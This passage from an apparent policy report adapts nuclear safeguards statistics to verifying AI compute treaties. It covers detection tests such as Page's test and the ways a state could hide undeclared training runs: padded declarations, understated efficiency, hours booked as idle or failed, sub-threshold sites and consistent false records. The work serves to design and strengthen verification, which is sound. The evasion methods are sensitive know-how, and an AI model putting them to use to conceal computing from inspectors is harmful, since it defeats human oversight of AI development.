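A treaty that allowed a fixed percentage of computing to go unexplained would therefore become weaker as fleets grew. At an MFU of 40%, 1% of a quarter's computing is 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the example site and 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20 such sites. For the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, it is 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for 62 runs at the EU line.

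According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew as fast while the significant quantity fell 3.5-fold a year, the tolerable percentage error would shrink almost ninefold every year. A treaty that halted chip production would stop the stock from growing but would not stop the significant quantity from falling.

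Checking each site separately helps detect a diversion that takes place entirely at one site, but not one that the state spreads evenly across sites. According to Sandia National Laboratories' software manual, the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech showed that dividing a balance into smaller areas does not improve the detection of a loss spread across them, and can make it worse. Smaller areas still help locate a loss.

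### Testing a series of balances

Avenhaus and Jaech's result applies to time as well. If a state takes material gradually and nobody knows the pattern of removals in advance, the most powerful test for a fixed period uses only the total for that period. Burr and Hamada later found that systematic errors do not change this conclusion.

Suppose the example site has a sigma of 1% and someone secretly uses 1% of its chip-hours every quarter. The inspector wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. Testing each quarter separately would detect the diversion about 37% of the time. Testing the sum of the four balances raises this to 64%, because the total diversion is four times as large as in one quarter, while the error in the total only doubles if the quarterly errors are independent. If the same bias affects all four quarters, the error also grows fourfold, and the chance of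 detection is 26%.

A sudden diversion, by contrast, is easier to detect when the accounts are closed more often. An undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP completed within one week would use 41% of that week's chip-hours. An inspector who closed the accounts weekly could reliably detect it even if sigma were almost 9%, after raising the alarm level to limit false alarms over the year. With quarterly accounts, sigma could be no more than 1%.

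Page's test, which factories also use for quality control, combines the two approaches by keeping a running score:

New score = max(0, old score + latest gap ÷ sigma − k)

Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps small random gaps from building up. Suppose k is 0.5 and four quarterly gaps are 1.2, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.5 sigma. None would set off an ordinary alarm at 1.645 sigma, but the score climbs from 0.7 to 1.6, 2.2 and 3.2. The fourth gap would therefore trigger an alarm set at 2.6, a level that would keep false alarms below 5% a year if the errors were independent. Inspectors can run two such tests together, one with a large k to catch sudden losses and one with a small k to catch slow ones.

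Bonner and colleagues simulated 13 tests on a year of monthly balances at hypothetical nuclear plants, with a false-alarm rate of 5% a year. One of the plants held a small inventory, and its systematic errors carried over from month to month. The table shows how often some of the tests detected a slow loss of 0.3 sigma every month and a sudden loss of 3 sigma in the sixth month.

| Test | Slow loss | Sudden loss |
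|---|---|---|
| Each month separately | 7% | 60% |
| Running total | 7% | 5% |
| One Page's test | 13% | 15% |
| Two Page's tests together | 10% | 76% |
| Best possible test if the inspector knew the pattern of loss | 15% | 98% |

The slow loss came to 3.6 sigma over the year, but even the best possible test would usually have missed it. At a simulated plant with a larger inventory, two Page's tests detected the slow loss 74% of the time. There, an error in one month's closing stock had the opposite effect on the next month's balance, so many of the errors cancelled. Chip-hours leave no inventory, so errors in AI accounts would not cancel this way, and the accounts would probably behave more like the plant in the table.

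Page's tests have another advantage for a new inspectorate, which is that they are less sensitive to uncertainty about measurement errors. When Bonner and colleagues allowed for large uncertainty in these errors at the plant with the larger inventory, the running total's chance of detecting a four-month loss ranged from 11 to 92%, while the chance for the paired Page's tests stayed above 96%.

More frequent accounting also makes false alarms more likely. If each balance has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest site would have a 19% chance of at least one a year with quarterly accounts and a 93% chance with weekly ones. To reduce that yearly chance to 5% with weekly accounts, the inspector would have to raise the alarm threshold from 1.645 to about 3.1 sigma. A diversion within one week would then have to reach 4.7 sigma to have a 95% chance of detection, compared with 3.29 sigma at the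 original threshold.

Fixed accounting periods also make a diversion harder to detect when it is split between two periods. Burr and colleagues describe a state that takes half a significant quantity in each of two years. At the example site, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP split equally between two quarters would have a 50% chance of detection in each and a 75% chance overall, compared with 95% if it fell within one quarter. An inspector could recalculate the balance every week for the previous 90 days, so that at least one period covered nearly the whole run. These overlapping balances would need a higher alarm level to avoid extra false alarms.

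### How long a run takes

The time an undeclared run takes depends on how much of the site it occupies. The times below assume an MFU of 40%.

| Share of the example site used | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10% | 3 days | 29 days |
| 3.2% | 9 days | 90 days |
| 1% | 29 days | 289 days |

If the operator used the whole site for an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of a quarter, the run would finish 87 days before the accounting period ended. After that, the inspector would still have to collect the readings, rerun samples of the declared work and investigate any gap. By then the model would already be in use. To prevent that, the inspector would have to detect the run before it ended.

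A crude daily balance could do this for the fastest runs. With a sigma of 10% and a 5% chance of a false alarm over 365 daily tests, the alarm threshold would be about 3.6 sigma. An undeclared job that took up 53% of a day's chip-hours would trigger the alarm 95% of the time. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the whole site would almost certainly trigger it after the first full day, with about a third of the work done.

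For this to work, operators would have to declare their jobs every day, and inspectors would have to verify them almost as quickly. Otherwise the operator could hide the run with a false declaration until it was over. Daily accounts would be too slow and too coarse for MIRI's limit. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the whole site would use only 29% of one day's chip-hours, so it would have about a 23% chance of triggering the alarm, and it would finish before the day's accounts closed.

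A small, slow run allows more time for detection but is harder to distinguish from accounting error. On 1% of the chips, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would last through three quarterly balances. With a sigma of 1% and independent errors, adding those three balances would give a 53% chance of detecting the run before it finished. If the errors came from a shared bias, the chance would be 26%.

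## How a state could use the slack

The error budget in the previous section assumed that errors were accidental. But a state that wants to break an agreement can keep its undeclared computing small enough to pass as error, or falsify its records so that the gap disappears. Nuclear inspectors had worked out responses to both strategies by the early 1980s.

### Two nuclear strategies

In an example from the IAEA's 1982 statistical manual, a plant starts with 1,000 units of material, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should end with 700. The operator removes 100 units after the inspector has verified the opening stock, which leaves 600. The example assumes perfect measurements and an inspector who checks everything.

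| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true closing stock of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A closing stock of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Shipments 20 too high and closing stock 30 too high | 50 | −50 | 100 |

An operator who records the true stock is diverting into MUF, and one who records 700 is diverting into D. Splitting the diversion evenly between the two strategies puts only 50 units in each statistic, which may be too few to trigger either alarm, but MUF − D still includes all 100.

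The manual also describes an operator who prepares an excuse by understating the opening stock by 100 units and the closing stock by 40. If the inspector notices, the operator can blame a measurement bias that affected both. MUF − D is still 100. This statistic misses only material that the operator never presents for inspection.

Hiding a loss in measurement error can work well at a large plant. Cochran estimated that a state could divert a significant quantity of plutonium without detection in about a month at a large reprocessing plant, and in about a year at a pilot plant with a tenth of the capacity.

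In AI accounts, small undeclared jobs would face a test on unaccounted chip-hours, while false declarations would face reruns and the inspector's own meters.

### When the state knows the alarm level

A state that knows the alarm level can choose how much to take, and when. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, model this as a game between an operator and an inspector. If an undetected diversion is worth 1 to the operator, diverting pays when

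β − (1 − β)b > −αh

Here β is the chance that the diversion escapes detection, b is the operator's loss if the inspector detects it, α is the false alarm probability and h is an honest operator's loss from a false alarm. If h is small, a 95% chance of detection deters the operator even when b is only about a twentieth of the gain. A diversion of one sigma has a 26% chance of detection, so b would have to be almost three times the gain to deter it.

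The model assumes that diverting less than a critical amount is worthless to the operator. This assumption fits bombs better than AI, where a slightly smaller training run usually produces a slightly weaker model. An AI developer may therefore find even a small diversion worthwhile.

Avenhaus and Zamir also work out how an operator could best spread a diversion over several periods. If the errors are independent, the amount taken in each period should be proportional to the variance of that period's balance. With a standard deviation of 2% in one quarter and 1% in the other three, the operator would take four-sevenths of the total in the noisy quarter. The inspector again does best by testing the total, and how the operator spreads the diversion then doesn't affect the chance of detection. The inspector can therefore publish the test without helping the operator.

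Publishing the alarm level may even help the inspector. In Avenhaus and Zamir's basic game, the operator won't always be honest, because if it were, the inspector would have no reason to raise alarms and diversion would be safe. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) considers an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it. Such an inspector could choose an alarm level at which the operator does slightly better by being honest, and keep to it even after years without a violation.

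The operator's remaining advantage is that it sees the early results. In another version of Avenhaus and Zamir's game, the operator diverts part of the material, looks at the first balance and gives up if the gap is too large. Suppose the operator of the example site splits a run of 3.29 sigma equally between two quarters with independent errors. A test on the sum with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the completed run 75% of the time. If the operator finished the run only when the first gap was smaller than the amount it had taken, the chance of detecting a completed run would fall to 57%. The inspector can respond by also raising an alarm after the first quarter if the gap is large enough, but this adds another chance of a false alarm.

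### Making declared work look larger

A nuclear operator can also gain slack by understating its equipment's capacity. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller's warning that the IAEA could not verify the capacity of a centrifuge plant. An operator could declare too low a capacity and enrich undeclared uranium between the inspectors' monthly visits.

An AI developer could similarly understate its efficiency, which would give it 43 million spare chip-hours in the earlier utilisation example. Timed reruns would expose most of the understatement, unless the developer submitted deliberately slow code.

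Instead of understating its efficiency, the developer could declare computation that it never carried out. Baker and colleagues describe three forms of this, each with its own check:

| Inflated declaration | Check | Limit of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The same job counted several times | Look for near-duplicates and require developers to reuse stored results | Some honest work is repetitive |
| Code that contains unnecessary calculations | Examine the code, and compare the model's performance with its declared compute | Code analysis may miss them, and performance varies widely |
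| Answers that the developer could predict without running the full model | Ask for intermediate results and reproduce them | Requires access to sensitive data and closely matched hardware |

Baker and colleagues consider unnecessary calculations the hardest to detect. Rerunning code padded with them can give exactly the declared result, because the padding doesn't affect the answer. They suggest storing the programs securely so that inspectors can examine them again later with better tools. This could deter a state that would need to keep a violation secret for years, but it wouldn't stop a run that finishes within a week.

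A developer could also exploit readings that fit more than one job. Baker and colleagues call the possibilities a "menu of options", and illustrate the problem with two servers that can perform different numbers of operations on two kinds of work:

| | Work A | Work B |
|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 100 operations | 200 operations |
| Server 2 | 200 operations | 100 operations |

The sensors can't tell which kind of work each server did. An operator could therefore declare work of type A on server 1 and type B on server 2, for a total of 200 operations, when it actually ran them the other way round and performed 400. It could then produce genuine results for the 200 declared operations and keep the other 200 secret.

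The proposed countermeasure is to accept only efficient combinations. The inspector would see that swapping the two jobs would have doubled the output, and would reject the declaration. The inspector could also reject declarations from honest operators who had put fast answers ahead of output, and would need to know how fast each type of server performs each kind of work. The trick depends on differences between servers, so it would offer little at the example site, where all the chips are the same.

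### Moving hours out of view

An operator could leave its declared training runs accurate and give the undeclared hours another label.

Recording them as idle is the easiest method to detect if each server has its own meter, but a single meter for the whole site could miss a small amount.

Failed jobs use power and may leave no finished result to check. An inspector could require operators to keep the code and checkpoints from failed jobs, rerun a sample of those jobs, and compare the site's failure rate with the rates at similar sites. But a new cluster may fail more often than an old one even if its operator is honest, and some failures destroy the records needed to explain them.

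Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work, such as physics simulations, to other types of chips or developing a separate test for it. The operator could also let inspectors see the work directly if it isn't sensitive. A weapons laboratory might refuse all three, and inspectors would then have to rely on the laboratory's own account of those hours.

Operators could also move hours between accounts by crediting one job to two sites, or to the quarters both before and after a closing date. A common register that gave each job a single identifier would prevent this double counting, much as nuclear accountants match each shipment with its receipt. The register would have to cover every company and state involved, and rivals may not want to share even a list of jobs.

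Moving hours from training to inference is harder to prevent, because the operator may use inference to write training data for another model. Scher and Thiergart suggest physically limiting inference chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but an outside connection too slow for large-scale training. This would make it difficult for groups to train a model together, but they could still produce training data, and better distributed training methods would weaken the limit.

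Finally, a state could keep computing out of the accounts altogether by using sites below the reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires registration only of sites with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Many smaller sites could train one model together over the internet. The draft forbids this, but the owner of any one site could deny taking part.

MIRI studied this loophole with a simulation and now proposes a memory limit as well. Any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to be registered. MIRI estimates that the limit would nearly double the cost of a secret training run for a frontier model and require five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians visiting any of these sites might report the network. These estimates extrapolate from published experiments to sizes that nobody has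 tried.

Lowering the threshold further would bring inspections closer to covering ordinary consumers' hardware. Baker and colleagues note that 100 high-end gaming cards have about the same computing power as 33 H100s.

### Slack agreed before inspections begin

A state doesn't have to cheat to gain slack. It can ask for it while the parties are negotiating how inspections will work.

The table shows how three concessions would change the smallest run that an inspector could reliably detect at the example site. It starts from the more precise version of the earlier error budget, the one with server meters and timed reruns. The yearly figures assume that the same bias lasts all year.

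| Terms | Smallest run reliably detected |
|---|---|
| Server meters, quarterly balances and no overhead allowance | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The same, with a 10% allowance that the operator doesn't need | 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The same as the first row, with yearly balances | 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The same as the first row, with one site meter | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| All three concessions | 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

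With all three concessions, the state could use 29% of the site's yearly chip-hours before detection became reliable. Yet each request has a legitimate justification. Clusters do lose time to restarts and repeated work, meters on every server reveal more about a company's business, and more frequent declarations cost more. Baker and colleagues expect the cost of most verification methods to rise roughly in proportion to their speed.

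Nuclear inspections have faced similar pressure. Cochran wrote in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member states kept IAEA inspections less frequent than the agency's own goals required.

Secrecy is probably the hardest objection to judge, because it can be sincere. In the early 1980s six countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, designed a safeguards approach for centrifuge plants. Inspectors needed access to the centrifuge halls, but operators feared that inspectors would learn how the machines worked. The resulting procedures tried to balance the need for surprise visits against that concern.

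AI companies have comparable concerns. An inspector can rerun a sample of users' requests only if the operator stores them, and those requests may contain medical records or classified intelligence. Some companies offer customers a service that keeps no data. If such promises prevented the inspector from checking 20% of the example site's active hours, the inspector would have to accept 38 million chip-hours on trust. At an MFU of 40%, that is enough for a training run of 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whether or not the operator intends to hide one.

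Baker and colleagues propose several compromises. Large customers could keep their own data and hand it over when asked, or the operator could delete it after a few days if the inspector had found no discrepancies. The inspector could also choose a random sample from hashes, without seeing the data, so the operator would need to store only that sample. Storing usage data would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it, so expense is a poor reason to refuse to store it.

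They also consider exempting customers with little data, but point out that these customers might not notice if the operator answered their requests with a somewhat smaller model and kept the computing it saved.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical checks that don't yet exist. A state that objected to detailed meters could therefore offer more inspections of its server rooms. If it refused both, the affected hours could count as unexplained under the agreement, which would penalize secrecy whether or not the state was honest.

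### How much each method could hide

The table ranks the methods roughly by how much computing each could conceal. For comparison, the example site has 216 million chip-hours available each quarter. The amounts in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Method | Possible concealment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sites below the reporting threshold | 16% of the example site for every 1,000 sites with 16 chips each | Arithmetic; the number of sites a state could keep secret is a judgement |
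| Inflated declarations | 44% if padding doubled the apparent size of every job | Judgement; nobody has measured how much padding inspectors would miss |
| Understated efficiency | 20% if the inspector's MFU is ten points too low; about 1% with timed reruns | Utilisation measured in real training runs |
| Hours booked as failed, idle or non-AI | 13% if the operator falsely claimed to lose a seventh of its active hours to restarts | One developer's reported losses; applying them elsewhere is a judgement |
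| Use kept within measurement error, or moved between periods | 2.3% a quarter, with an even chance of detection | The earlier error budget |
| The menu of options | Almost nothing with identical chips; half the computing in the two-server example | An invented example |

The sites at the top of the table have no fixed limit. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than six times the number at the example site. In groups of 16, the smuggled chips would fill about 41,000 locations. This method ranks first for the computing it could hide, but keeping that many locations secret would be extremely difficult, so it ranks much lower for its chance of success.

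Understating efficiency is the method with the best evidence, and inspectors already have a good idea of how to limit it. Inflating declarations could hide more, but how it ranks depends on how well inspectors can recognise unnecessary code. Researchers could test this by having one team pad training programs and another try to find the padding.

A state could also combine methods. Five methods that each hid 2% of the site's chip-hours would together free enough for three training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter. Here too, testing the total would work better than testing each category separately.

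### Keeping false records consistent

A false entry that closes one gap can open another. Suppose the operator of the example site records 20 million active chip-hours as idle. The declared activity would then account for about 15 GWh less electricity than the computing equipment used. If the site has only one meter, the operator could attribute the difference to cooling and claim a PUE of about 1.25 instead of 1.17. A meter on the cooling plant would show that this was false, so the operator would have to tamper with that meter too. The operator could instead declare networking equipment that doesn't exist, but an inspector could count the equipment.

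The operator would also need its staff's accounts to match its declaration. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and an employee who knows nothing about a violation may still know something that contradicts the declaration. For example, an engineer might say that a team had 5,000 chips in March when the declaration lists 10,000. Baker and colleagues suggest asking employees for such details in interviews, or letting them check the declarations that concern their own work. They warn that a state might defeat these checks by dividing the work so that few people know enough to reveal a violation, and by choosing loyal staff for those roles.

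Cross-checks lose most of their value if one party controls all the records. A state in that position could take every figure from a simulated quarter in which it complied, then add realistic errors so that the records didn't agree suspiciously well.

Inspectors could make this harder by collecting records as the work happens. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply a value partway through a job that affects the job's later results, which would show that the operator had not calculated those results in advance. The state would then have less opportunity to adjust one record after seeing another. But it could still deliver false records on time if it had planned them all before the quarter began, so the inspector would need at least one measurement that the state could not alter.
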